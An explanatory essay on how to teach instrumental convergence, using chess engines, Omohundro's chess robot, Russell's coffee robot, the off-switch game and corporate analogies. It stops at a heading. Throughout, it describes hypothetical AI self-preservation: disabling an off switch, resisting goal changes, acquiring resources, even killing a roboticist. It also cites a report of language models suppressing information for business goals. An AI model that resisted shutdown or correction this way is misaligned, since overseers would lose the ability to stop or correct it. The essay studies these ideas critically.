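# Teaching instrumental convergence to newcomers without implying machine malice

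## What instrumental convergence claims and how newcomers misread it

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different aims will often share a few intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, because those goals help with almost any aim. An agent is anything that chooses its actions to bring about some outcome, such as a person, and companies and computer programs may also be agents. The idea comes from research on artificial intelligence, where writers use it to explain why a machine with a dull and innocent task could still come into conflict with people. Newcomers often misread it as a claim that machines will come to hate people, that they have a survival instinct, or that a revolt is certain.

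Suppose a woman buys a plane ticket to visit her sister. Seeing her sister is a final goal (some writers say terminal goal), which she pursues for its own sake. Buying the ticket is an instrumental goal, or subgoal, which she pursues only because it helps with something else. If her sister came to her instead, she wouldn't need the ticket. A surgeon going to a conference and a student going home for a funeral are on the same flight. The three passengers have unrelated final goals, but they all bought tickets and got to the airport on time, and a stranger could have predicted this without knowing why they were traveling.

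In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) applied this reasoning to machines. He argued that certain "drives" will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, and that engineers will have to design such systems carefully to keep them from doing harm. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 presentation, Omohundro (2009) described the main drives: a system will improve itself, protect its goals from change, protect itself from shutdown and damage, and acquire resources.

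The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He proposed that some things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list closely matches Omohundro's but includes better technology as a separate item. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow says Bostrom counsels humility about the ends of a superintelligent machine, but not about its means.

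Omohundro's claim is stronger than Bostrom's, a difference teachers tend to overlook. Omohundro wrote that the drives *will* appear whatever the design, while Bostrom wrote only that they are *likely* in *many* agents.

### The argument, step by step

Staying in operation is the instrumental goal people remember. An agent can do more to achieve a future goal if it is still running, and Bostrom points out that this holds even for an agent that places no value on its own survival. An agent also has reason to keep its final goals unchanged, because it can expect to achieve less of what it wants today if it pursues something else tomorrow. Self-improvement helps because better reasoning leads to better choices, and resources help because nearly every project uses matter, energy, space or time.

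Set out in order, and with its assumptions showing, the reasoning goes like this:

1. An agent has a final goal and plans for it: it predicts what its possible actions would lead to and picks those that serve the goal best. This assumes an agent that plans, and whose predictions take in the wider world and its own place there.
2. The goal concerns the future, and the agent's later actions can still affect the outcome. This assumes a goal with some reach in time.
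3. In the agent's circumstances, some condition (still running, say, or having more resources) raises the chance of success by more than the alternatives would. This assumes an environment in which the subgoal really helps.
4. The same is true for many other final goals, so agents that aim at quite different things have a reason to secure the same condition. This assumes a wide range of goals, though not all of them.
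5. An agent acts on that reason if nothing else it values, and no cost or risk, weighs more heavily on the other side. This assumes that no stronger consideration opposes it.

Each assumption can fail, including the assumption that the system plans. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the space of moves its designers gave it to search, so it cannot start scheming about its power supply. That is correct for a program that searches only over board positions, but it doesn't refute the argument for a system that plans over the wider world, including its power supply. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a stricter version of the planning assumption, in which the agent always picks whatever gives the best expected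 result by its own scoring of outcomes. Tarsney calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption".

The condition about time is easier to see. A program whose goal ends with its next answer gains nothing by running tomorrow.

To be worth pursuing, a subgoal has to be better than the agent's other options, not just better than doing nothing. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an example that fits the traveller above. A $20,000 ticket would get her to the right city, which is more useful than staying at home, but buying it makes no sense if somebody else sells the seat for $400. Bostrom describes further cases in which a subgoal fails this test. An agent with reliable advisers may need little knowledge of its own, and a latecomer may find that rivals already hold all the resources worth having. An agent may even have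 reason to alter its final goals, for instance so that others can trust its promises.

Opposing considerations matter most for the question of danger, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, has pressed them hardest. Money would help with many of his goals, he writes, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He therefore pulls apart three claims that Bostrom's wording runs together or leaves open:

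- certain things are useful for a wide range of goals;
- a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them;
- those agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad objects that writers support the mildest of these and then draw conclusions from the most extreme. Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis and finds at least some truth in the idea that agents tend by default to seek power, but he too needs two more premises to get from there to catastrophe. The first is that developers will find it hard to be confident, before they release a system, that training has removed this tendency. The second is that a system with superhuman abilities that values power as a means would endanger humanity. Tarsney says he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves. He also reports that Gallow accepts some convergent goals but doubts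 that power is one of them.

The claim about usefulness has the broadest support, even among critics, and a lesson can present it without assuming the premises about catastrophe. A lesson that goes on to cover human disempowerment also needs those premises, and an honest teacher will say so when introducing them.

The five steps use only a goal, a forecast and a comparison of options. None of them involves hatred, fear, resentment or ambition. At most, they show that many agents, in many situations, will have a reason to secure these things and will act on it unless something outweighs it. They do not show that this will always happen.

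### Three misreadings, and their opposite

The *malice misreading* is the belief that instrumental convergence means AI systems will hate people or want to harm them. In the argument, any harm to people is either a side effect of a plan or a means of carrying it out, and the agent may have no attitude toward them at all. The misreading is not entirely the learner's fault. In his Memphis talk, Omohundro said that a carelessly designed chess robot would behave like a "human sociopath" with an obsession, and a listener who remembers only one phrase from the talk will probably remember that one.

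The *drive misreading* takes the claim to say that AI systems will have a built-in urge to survive or dominate, as animals do. A learner might say, "It'll be scared of dying, like any living thing." The misreading starts with the technical term "drive". Omohundro defined his drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which doesn't mention feeling. But in ordinary English a drive is something one feels, like hunger, and Bostrom objected to the word in a footnote for this reason, writing that it suggests a tug that willpower may sometimes resist. Filing a tax return may well be a convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, since it averts trouble that would interfere with many of their other aims, but no one would normally say they have a drive to file taxes. Despite his definition, even Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal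 drives*, introduced the tendencies as being "like human or animal drives".

An urge and an instrumental reason lead to different predictions. An animal that fears death will struggle even when its death would serve its offspring, but an agent with a purely instrumental reason to keep running loses that reason once its goal no longer depends on staying on. Bostrom notes that software which can copy itself need not put much value on preserving any particular copy. A learner who mistakes the instrumental reason for a drive will expect resistance to shutdown everywhere, while one who has followed the steps of the argument will first ask what the system is for and whether shutdown would interfere with that.

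Calling something a misreading means that it gets the claim wrong, which does not settle how every future machine will behave. The GreaterWrong entry gives the example of human curiosity. Natural selection gave people an independent appetite for finding things out, whereas a pure planner would only estimate what the information was worth. The entry allows that some ways of developing AI might likewise produce systems with separate appetites. Nobody could derive those appetites from instrumental convergence, because they would be a further fact about those systems.

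The *inevitability misreading* turns a claim about tendencies under stated conditions into the claim that every capable AI must turn against people. A newcomer might say, "So any AI that gets smart enough will attack us in the end." Hot Air, an American commentary site, made this mistake in the headline of a 2014 post about Omohundro's work, *Why there will be a robot uprising*. Omohundro's frequent use of "will" makes the misreading easy, and his qualification that designers can counteract the tendencies is brief and easy to leave out of a headline. GreaterWrong's entry is more careful. It explains that a claim of instrumental convergence describes the range of possible agents and is not a forecast of what any particular laboratory will build. Engineers who want a system without the tendency would have to design for that deliberately, and the entry leaves open how likely they are to try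 or to succeed.

A learner who no longer holds any of these three misreadings can still make the opposite mistake, assuming that a machine without malice must be harmless because it has no feelings and only does what we set it to do. Omohundro's paper argues against a similar assumption, that systems with harmless goals will be harmless. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose one final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced the most digits, and stop when something else produced more. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the danger comes from a system securing resources and avoiding shutdown, whatever its reason for doing so.

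Bostrom's conclusion falls between the errors. He wrote that "we cannot blithely assume" that a machine with an innocuous goal would keep clear of human interests, which is a much weaker claim than predicting that it would attack people.

### Accuracy, understanding and persuasion

Anyone who explains the thesis has to choose a framing, meaning the example, analogy or wording used to convey it. A framing can be accurate, comprehensible or persuasive, and these qualities are easy to confuse. It is accurate if it matches the argument, including its conditions. It is comprehensible if learners can afterwards restate the idea and apply it to new cases, which should include one where the subgoal does not help. It is persuasive if it leads people to believe the claim or worry about it.

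In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduces the argument for self-protection to a single conditional sentence. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding it and explaining it to friends, while adults at his lectures had stood up red in the face to shout objections. This is an anecdote from an interested party, and nobody checked whether the boy could name an exception. Still, it makes it hard to believe that people reject the thesis simply because they fail to follow it. Thorstad plainly follows it and rejects the strong form for reasons he gives at length.

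Some of Omohundro's hecklers, on the other hand, may have misunderstood him. He says they complained, among other things, that he was "anthropomorphizing" or that his point applied only to evolved or emotional systems. Those are natural objections to a speaker who seems to be crediting machines with animal urges. If so, taking "drives" to mean such urges, which frightens some listeners, led these ones to dismiss the whole idea. A teacher who counted only alarmed listeners would miss both groups.

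An explanation of instrumental convergence can be clear and persuasive but inaccurate. A prediction of a robot uprising, for example, is easy to understand and may well persuade, but it misstates the claim. Bostrom's definition is accurate, but a newcomer may have to read it three times to understand it.

Different evidence bears on each test. Comparing an explanation with the five steps can show whether it is accurate. Mathematicians can prove precise versions of the thesis, but a proof covers only the agents and environments that meet its assumptions. The behaviour of real AI systems can show that something like the predicted conduct occurs, but its cause may remain disputed, and an incident alone is no evidence of what a beginner learned from hearing about it. Records of courses, interviews and surveys show what teachers did and what people said in response, but without a comparison group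 they cannot show that a particular wording caused the reaction. Experiments that give different wordings to different people can show this, but only for the outcomes the researchers measured. If they measured worry or agreement, comprehension remains unknown. Research on science teaching does measure comprehension, but in other subjects, so a teacher who applies its results is assuming that AI resembles those subjects in the ways that matter.

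## Explaining with chess engines and coffee-fetching robots

A teacher can check an example against the five steps of the argument with pencil and paper. A good first example is a chess engine, a program that chooses chess moves. Hardly anyone thinks it has feelings, and a learner can work through its calculation by hand. Someone who plays far worse than the engine can't predict its next move but can predict that it won't give away a rook for nothing.

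### How an engine saves a rook and gives up a queen

A traditional chess engine searches by listing its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth. It then scores the positions at the ends of these lines and picks the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent will always choose the reply worst for the engine. The usual scoring starts with material, counting a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Checkmate, an attack on the king that the other side cannot escape, wins the game, so the engine scores it far above any number of pieces, say at 1,000.

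Suppose the engine plays White. Its queen and rook stand on the same open column, with the queen in front. A black bishop attacks the rook, which the queen protects. Black's king sits on its back row behind three pawns, one of which has moved forward, leaving the king an escape square. A black rook guards the back row from the corner, and no other black piece can interfere. Here are three of White's possible moves, scored by the change in material.

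| White's move | What follows if Black replies as well as possible | Score with the escape square | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the rook to safety | No captures | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the rook and push a pawn elsewhere | Bishop takes rook (−5), queen takes bishop (+3) | −2 | −2 |
| Queen to Black's back row, with check | Rook takes queen (−9), rook takes rook (+5) | −4 | +1,000 (checkmate) |

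When the black king has an escape square, the engine moves its rook to safety. If the black pawn is back where it started, the king has no way out. The same calculation, with the same piece values, then makes the engine give up its queen, because Black has to take it and White's rook can then deliver mate. Winning is the final goal, and the pieces are worth keeping only as far as they help the engine win.

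An engine that searched only two half-moves ahead would stop at the point where Black has taken the queen, score the line at −9 and reject it. The material count stands in for the chance of winning only when the search can't reach the end of the game.

### Changing the goal

If a chess engine played by the usual rules but aimed only to bring a knight to one chosen square, its other pieces would still be useful. A rook could capture whatever guards the square, and a second knight would be a spare. The engine would also have to protect its king, because a checkmate would end the game before the knight arrived. But the ranking of the pieces would change. The engine might give up its queen to save its last knight, unless it had a pawn that could still reach the far row and become a new knight. Once the knight reached its square, none of the pieces would have any further use.

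*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes a milder change of goal in a real program. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. Researchers trained it under several altered sets of rules and used the results of its games to estimate how much each type of piece was worth. One variant counted stalemate, in which a player who is not in check has no legal move, as a win instead of a draw. The estimated piece values were close to those for ordinary chess. This result fits the idea of convergence, but it is a weak test because the change to what counts as winning is small.

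In antichess, also called losing chess, a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces and must capture whenever possible. An engine with this goal has no reason to save a rook from a bishop, and may do best to offer it. Hoarding material, which served both of the earlier goals, now gets in the way. Having a choice of moves may still be useful. In one opening, White soon has only one legal move, a capture, after which Black can choose among four captures. A learner who asks what would help in antichess, if not extra pieces, has understood the idea better than one who has memorised that agents collect resources.

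Teaching antichess is therefore worth the extra five minutes. Without it, newcomers tend to conclude that instrumental convergence applies to all goals, when the thesis covers only "most goals" or "a wide range of goals". Omohundro also makes an exception for what he calls "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, and adds that they aren't relevant for most real systems. He may be right, but chess examples can't support that claim, because it is about which goals people will build into machines.

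### Where chess misleads

Chess is played against an opponent, so whatever helps White hurts Black. A learner who imagines the AI system as White is likely to cast humanity as Black, which comes close to misreading the AI as malicious. Experts sometimes encourage this. Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a 2016 article by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, compares the danger to "a kind of global chess match" against machines whose objectives conflict with ours. None of the five steps needs an opponent, but much of the usefulness of extra pieces in chess comes from having one. Without the black pieces, an engine whose goal is to place a knight on a certain square needs only the knight. Outside chess, resources are useful even without an opponent, as fuel is to a driver alone on an empty road.

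A sharper learner may object that the engine protects its rook because a programmer assigned rooks a value of 5. This objection is fair for older engines. A program written at Los Alamos in 1956 had only about 600 instructions, looked four half-moves ahead and scored the resulting board partly by a material count that its programmers had supplied. The queen sacrifice shows that an engine will give up material to win, but it doesn't show that the values it assigns to pieces came from the goal of winning.

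AlphaZero is a better answer because nobody gave it piece values. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) compared its judgments of positions with the material score used by Stockfish, a conventional engine, at different stages of training. The paper found that AlphaZero learned the importance of material mostly between training steps 10,000 and 30,000, out of a million, and refined it afterwards. Over the same period it gradually began to account for mobility, or how freely the pieces can move. With a pawn set at 1, *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* estimates a knight at 3.05, a bishop at 3.33, a rook at 5.63 and a queen at 9.5, close to the values beginners learn. These figures estimate how strongly each piece is associated with winning, and the program does not contain them as a list. They are still good evidence that a system trained only to win can come to treat pieces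 as useful without anyone telling it to.

The remaining gap is the most serious for a lesson about AI risk. An ordinary engine plans only chess moves, and none of them would stop someone from unplugging it. Learners miss this if they conclude that because the engine protects its rook, it would also protect itself.

### Omohundro's chess-playing robot

Omohundro tries to close this gap by giving the chess player a body and some knowledge of its surroundings. In his 2013 version, the robot's goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. A roboticist assures nervous visitors that he can always unplug it. The robot would win no more games once unplugged, so it forms the subgoal of preventing that. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to stop him permanently. Money would pay for chess books and tutors, so the robot also has a reason to rob banks. It would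 also resist being made to play checkers, since that would leave less time for chess.

The Responsible Intelligent Systems blog post from Utrecht that objected to this line of argument considers such an extension and calls it begging the question. If we teach chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill people, the post argues, we shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent. This is a weaker rebuttal than its tone suggests, because the post grants that a chess player with such wider abilities could find the tactics Omohundro describes. A teacher who uses the robot should say openly that it is a different kind of machine, not a chess engine with more computing power. The lesson is about what that kind of machine would have reason to do.

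Whether the robot has a reason to resist being unplugged also depends on how its goal is worded. "As many games as possible" has no end date, so every extra hour of operation serves the goal. If the goal were to win the current game, unplugging the robot after checkmate wouldn't interfere with it. Resistance isn't automatic in Omohundro's account either. He writes that a system may agree to change its goals if it expects something worse otherwise, such as being shut down. The robot that resists a switch to checkers might therefore accept it if the alternative were being unplugged.

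The robot example has a different weakness as a teaching tool. Omohundro repeats the sociopath comparison from his Memphis talk and adds that the robot will become a "killer". He reasons that the robot's goal lacks anything that counts against murder, but most listeners think of a sociopath as having something nasty in him. The example reached the public in that form. Cision's *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, a publisher's press release about Omohundro's work, likens the scenario to a *Terminator* plot and then compares the machine to "a human being or animal seeking self-preservation". These two consecutive sentences invite the malice misreading and then the drive misreading.

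Omohundro's one-sentence version, which his nephew could repeat, uses the same robot and avoids most of this. The argument is roughly that if your goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means you play none, then you should try to avoid being turned off. It leaves out the murdered roboticist and makes both conditions explicit, so a teacher can deny either one and ask what changes. For example, if an identical robot will take over the game as soon as this one stops, being turned off no longer means less chess, and the reason to resist mostly disappears.

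### Fetching the coffee

Stuart Russell gives an even shorter version in his 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, where he asks the audience to remember one thing, that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot told to fetch coffee identifies being switched off as a way it could fail, so it disables its off switch.

The coffee-fetching robot avoids several faults of the chess examples. The errand has no opponent, the robot isn't obsessed with anything, and no programmer has given its survival a score. The story centres on the off switch, which a chess engine leaves out of its search. The goal also has an end, so a learner can see that the robot's reason for staying on runs out once the coffee is on the table. Russell's 2016 article explains that such a machine preserves itself because it can't achieve its purpose if it is dead, not because self-preservation is innate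 or something people put there.

The line doesn't compare disabling the switch with other options. Disabling it takes time and may draw attention. If nobody is about to press the switch, a robot designed to deliver coffee may do better to walk to the counter. The line shows that being switched off would be bad for the errand, which is at most the third step of the argument. Whether the robot would disable the switch depends on how likely an interruption is, what drawbacks preventing it would have, and what other goals the robot was designed to pursue.

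Russell embellishes the line heavily in his talk. The robot uses a taser on the other customers in Starbucks, and he says the story is "exactly the plot" of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the ship's computer HAL kills members of the crew. The audience laughed at the Starbucks line, and the joke shows how little the robot's goal covers. But a film about a murderous computer is an odd comparison for an example whose great merit is that it involves no malice.

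Russell has also been inconsistent about feelings. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he explains that a machine would resist being switched off "not because it 'wants to stay alive'" but because it would otherwise fail at its objective. This clearly corrects the drive misreading. But later in the article, he responds to the AI researcher Yann LeCun's claim that machines will have no destructive emotions unless we build them in by saying that the machine will have "those emotions anyway, as subgoals". A subgoal isn't an emotion. Even if LeCun is right about emotions, the coffee robot would still have a reason to disable its off switch. Teachers can use Russell's first explanation without his reply to LeCun.

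### The off-switch game

In his talk, Russell says that the robot's resistance "seems to be inevitable", then immediately adds that this assumes the robot has a definite objective. His slides for a talk, posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, pair the coffee line with the exception that a robot uncertain about its objective won't behave this way. The slides treat "fetch some coffee" as a clue that the person values coffee more than the robot would otherwise have supposed, and the robot tries to leave everything else as it found it.

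*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, presents a small mathematical model of this. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know how good it would be for the woman it works for. Its only goal is to satisfy her preferences, whatever they are. The robot moves first and has three choices: act at once and bypass her off switch, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

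Say the plan is to walk into her meeting with the coffee. The robot puts the chance that she would be glad at 0.6, and counts that as +10. It puts the chance that she would be mortified at 0.4, and counts that as −10. She knows which it is. The expected values are:

- act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switch itself off: 0
- wait for her decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting scores 4 more than the next best choice because her veto prevents a 0.4 chance of losing 10. The robot has no reason to switch itself off either, since that scores 0, the lowest of the three choices.

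Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They compare this to a standard theorem in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value. Even if the robot were 95 percent sure she would be glad, waiting would be worth 9.5 and acting only 9. At complete certainty both are worth 10, and the robot has no preference between them.

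Keeping the off switch working is now the instrumental goal. The robot defers to her because her decision gives it information it needs, not out of affection or obedience.

#### What the result assumes

The model's largest assumption is that the robot already aims at the woman's preferences and is uncertain about them. The model doesn't cover how to build such a robot. It also assumes that waiting has no downside.

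Then there is the woman's judgment. Suppose she makes the wrong choice one time in five, whichever way the truth lies. The value of waiting falls from 6 to 4, which still beats acting at once. If she is wrong 40 percent of the time it falls to 2, and the robot has nothing to gain by asking. For the robot that is 95 percent sure, the break-even point comes much sooner, when she is wrong one time in twenty. With these payoffs, the robot defers only as long as she is less likely to be mistaken than it is. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people err mostly when little is at stake, and they find the same trade-off between human error and the robot's uncertainty.)

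A switch that trips at random carries no information about whether the plan is good. If lightning stopped the robot half the time, whether or not the plan was good, staying exposed would be worth 1 and acting at once would be worth 2. So the same robot could have good reason to shield itself from lightning and still leave her switch alone.

Resisting shutdown is sometimes the better outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. When the host of Russell's TED talk asked whether engineers could hardwire a rule to comply with any shutdown, Russell called it "a terrible idea" and brought up a self-driving car with a five-year-old. This example is useful for a class that has come to see resistance to shutdown as a sign of ill will, because the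 car would ignore the switch for its passenger's sake.

#### The main objection

The robot defers to the human only while it has something to learn from her, so the benefit of leaving the switch alone shrinks as it learns her preferences. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the game so that chance first sets the value of the action. It describes how a robot that is too certain of what the human wants, and knows she is irrational, has less reason to let her switch it off, while one that is too uncertain keeps asking and is too inefficient to be useful.

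The host of the TED talk raised a version of this objection, asking what would stop a very intelligent robot from deciding that knowledge is better than ignorance. Russell answered that the robot is meant to learn, and that it will "only become more certain as it becomes more correct". If so, the loss of deference does little harm, because a robot that is sure and right rarely needs correcting. But a robot that learned badly and became sure of something false would lose its reason to defer when people most needed to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct.

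They acknowledge another limitation, that in their game the woman's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could find out for itself whether she would welcome the interruption, it could disable the switch, investigate and then decide. Its expected value would also be 6, but she would have no say.

Making the robot extremely uncertain doesn't solve the problem. In the simulations, raising its uncertainty beyond what the evidence warranted reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

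#### What it does for the inevitability misreading

The objection limits what the game can show about safety, but a teacher can still use the game to correct the inevitability misreading by adding one calculation. Suppose the robot instead has the plain coffee goal, worth 10 on delivery no matter how the woman feels about it. She would still stop it 40 percent of the time, so waiting is now worth 6 and going ahead is worth 10, and the robot bypasses the switch. The woman, the switch and the plan are the same as before, so the robot's reason to resist comes from the change in its final goal.

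A learner who has done both calculations can see that a capable machine doesn't have to resist being switched off, and can identify the premise that makes the difference. But the game could also mislead them into thinking that a little doubt makes any machine safe. The calculation with the woman who is wrong 40 percent of the time can quickly prevent that mistake.

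## Explaining with corporations and other organisations

Large companies are a tempting way to explain instrumental convergence because everyone in a typical class has dealt with them. A bakery chain, a shipping line and a phone maker sell different things, but all three want cash, lenders who trust them, secure legal standing and some influence over their regulators. Companies can also do damage that no one in them wished for. If the shipping line switches to a cheaper, dirtier fuel, the air in the harbour gets worse, though the company's managers may have thought only about the fuel bill.

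This example matches the argument in several ways. A company forecasts, compares options and acts in the wider world. Unlike an ordinary chess engine, it also plans for its own survival. The things it gathers are useful for many purposes. The harm in the harbour is a side effect of a plan and isn't motivated by hatred.

The comparison assumes that a company is itself an agent, not just a group of agents. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) sets out philosophers' arguments for this. French located the agency in a company's organisation chart and decision rules, which turn the intentions of many individuals into one corporate decision. List counts anything as an agent if it represents how things are, is motivated towards how it would like them to be, and can act on both. He includes firms, courts and states if they are suitably organised. Robert Miles, in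 the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, agrees that a company is "pretty much" an agent, but warns that its stated goals may differ from its actual ones.

### Money as an end and money as a means

Making money may be a poor example of an instrumental goal for a company, because it is arguably what the company is in business to do. If profit is its final goal, its accumulation of money isn't evidence of an instrumental goal, just as hoarding pawns wouldn't be in a chess engine whose aim was to own pawns. The bakery chain and the shipping line sell different products, but if both exist to make a profit, those products are different means to the same end. The fourth step of the argument needs agents with different ends that rely on the same means.

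Whether profit is a company's final goal is debatable. Owners presumably want the profit for something else, such as a pension, and some bakery founders care more about the bread. Credit and political influence are subgoals even for a company that seeks only profit. Still, newcomers shouldn't have to settle what a company is for before learning what a subgoal is.

Organisations with a mission avoid the problem. A university exists for learning, a lifeboat charity for rescue and a church for worship. None of them exists to own shares, yet each may build an endowment, a fund of invested money whose returns it spends each year. A $10 million endowment that pays out 4 percent a year provides $400,000 for teaching at a university, or for fuel and crew training at a lifeboat charity. These organisations also guard their legal status, and many write their purposes into charters that are hard to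 amend, much as an agent has reason to keep its final goals unchanged.

A charity that exists to clear one minefield, and has exactly the $10 million the job costs, would be a useful exception to this variant. If it lived off a 4 percent annual return, the work would take 25 years, and people would go on walking past live mines in the meantime. The charity would also have no use for the fund afterwards, so it should spend the money. A learner who can say why this charity differs from the university has understood the condition about time.

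Endowments can also fail as examples of instrumental goals. Trustees may grow proud of the fund and start protecting it even when this harms students. By then they value the money for itself, as curious people value knowledge.

### Savings without a planner

Companies that run out of money close, and this alone could produce much of the pattern. Imagine 100 bakeries whose owners never think about reserves. By chance, half have savings and half don't. A bad winter closes 5 of the bakeries with savings and 45 of those without. In spring, 45 of the 50 survivors have savings, so a visitor might mistakenly conclude that bakers are prudent.

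*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (AI Impacts, 2024) treats this kind of selection pressure as a separate source of danger, in which competition favours any behaviour that survives well. Selection also works differently from instrumental convergence. It needs many organisations, some of which fail over time, whereas a planning agent can work out on its first day that savings are useful, even if nobody before it has ever gone broke.

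The endowment example is also subject to survivorship bias, since the old universities we know are the ones that lasted. A newly founded charity is a better example. If its treasurer proposes a reserve at the first meeting and explains why, the class can see the planning happen.

### Staff, courts and rivals

Many considerations may outweigh a company's instrumental reason to do something. The Arbital entry *Corporations vs. superintelligences* points out that an executive may pass up the most profitable course for fear of personal legal liability. Managers who had a rival's chief executive killed would risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to the company. Even tobacco companies, which the entry uses as an example of psychopathic conduct towards outsiders, are made up of people who would balk at a plan that destroyed them too. The entry concludes that companies follow some convergent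 strategies some of the time. A company may act as if it wants to survive, or as if its executives are too lazy to respond to a competitor.

The law restrains the company as well as its staff. Chesterman notes in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) that a company's decisions ultimately trace back to human beings, and that when someone uses a company for fraud, courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and hold the people behind it responsible. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) describes the state's power to dissolve a corporation as an existing off-switch. A company may lobby against a law that would close it, roughly as the thesis predicts, but its employees seldom physically resist the bailiffs.

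### From malice to greed, and from greed to capitalism

Newcomers who learn the idea from corporations are unlikely to think that AI systems will hate us, but they may decide that the systems will be greedy, which is little better. Greed is a felt appetite, so they have replaced the malice misreading with a form of the drive misreading. A teacher can quickly correct this by asking them why the lifeboat charity saves money.

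Politics is harder to deal with. Miles says people who compare corporations to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans) draw different conclusions "mostly along political lines". Some want corporations tightly controlled or abolished. Others think corporations have made us rich with only minor side effects, so AI needn't worry us. A third group hopes to learn how to control AI from the way we control companies. This is his impression rather than a count, but a learner could reach any of these conclusions from an existing opinion of big business, without following the argument about subgoals.

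The science fiction writer Ted Chiang wrote the most developed version of the first conclusion in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), an essay for BuzzFeed. The essay starts from Elon Musk's story of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang correctly notes that Musk isn't necessarily worried about a malicious computer, and that human extinction in the story is an unintended side effect. He then asks why technologists find this believable, and answers that it is familiar to them because they run companies that pursue a goal with no thought for the consequences.

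Chiang argues that corporations, like the strawberry machine, lack insight, by which he means the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. The people in charge presumably have it, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He concludes that Silicon Valley has "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

Chiang rejects the theory that technology companies spread the fear to distract people from the companies' conduct, because Mark Zuckerberg would gain from such a distraction yet was complacent about AI. Chiang also doesn't want to abandon capitalism completely. But he thinks the fears reveal the habits of technologists and not a real threat. An earlier headline was blunter: "The Real Danger To Civilization Isn't AI: It's Runaway Capitalism." Two days after the essay appeared, Salon (2017) ran an article on whether predatory capitalism will destroy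 life on earth, and the discussion no longer covered the strawberry machine's subgoals.

Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), accepts that corporations resemble superintelligent AI but rejects the inference drawn from the resemblance. Fusion power plants resemble stars, he writes, and nobody concludes that fusion power will never exist. He adds that the worry came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky before the billionaires took it up. The first reply refutes the headline. The second hardly matters, because a fear can be correct regardless of who had it first. Several readers commented that Alexander hadn't answered the substance of Chiang's argument, and others that Chiang was really writing about capitalism and was right to.

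Chiang says the idea of superintelligence is so vague that one could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that only proves theorems. But instrumental convergence applies to the mathematician too, since it could use more computers, much like Bostrom's calculator of pi. Chiang also hopes that a truly intelligent machine would have insight, which conflicts with his own account of corporations. If executives can see that a policy is harmful and the company continues it because it is rewarded for other things, then seeing the harm isn't enough to stop it. A machine might likewise understand our objections and have a goal to which they make no difference.

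Part of Chiang's essay still holds, because companies build most of the leading AI systems and decide what they are for. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports that language models given ordinary business objectives, such as prioritising shareholder value, develop strategies for suppressing inconvenient information. Chiang has kept to his view, and kottke.org's *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* quotes him applying it to most fears about AI. He is worth reading in a class on AI policy. In a class on instrumental convergence, the example of a medieval monastery storing grain in case of a bad harvest is enough to show that the reason to save doesn't depend on capitalism.

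### Why corporations haven't finished us off

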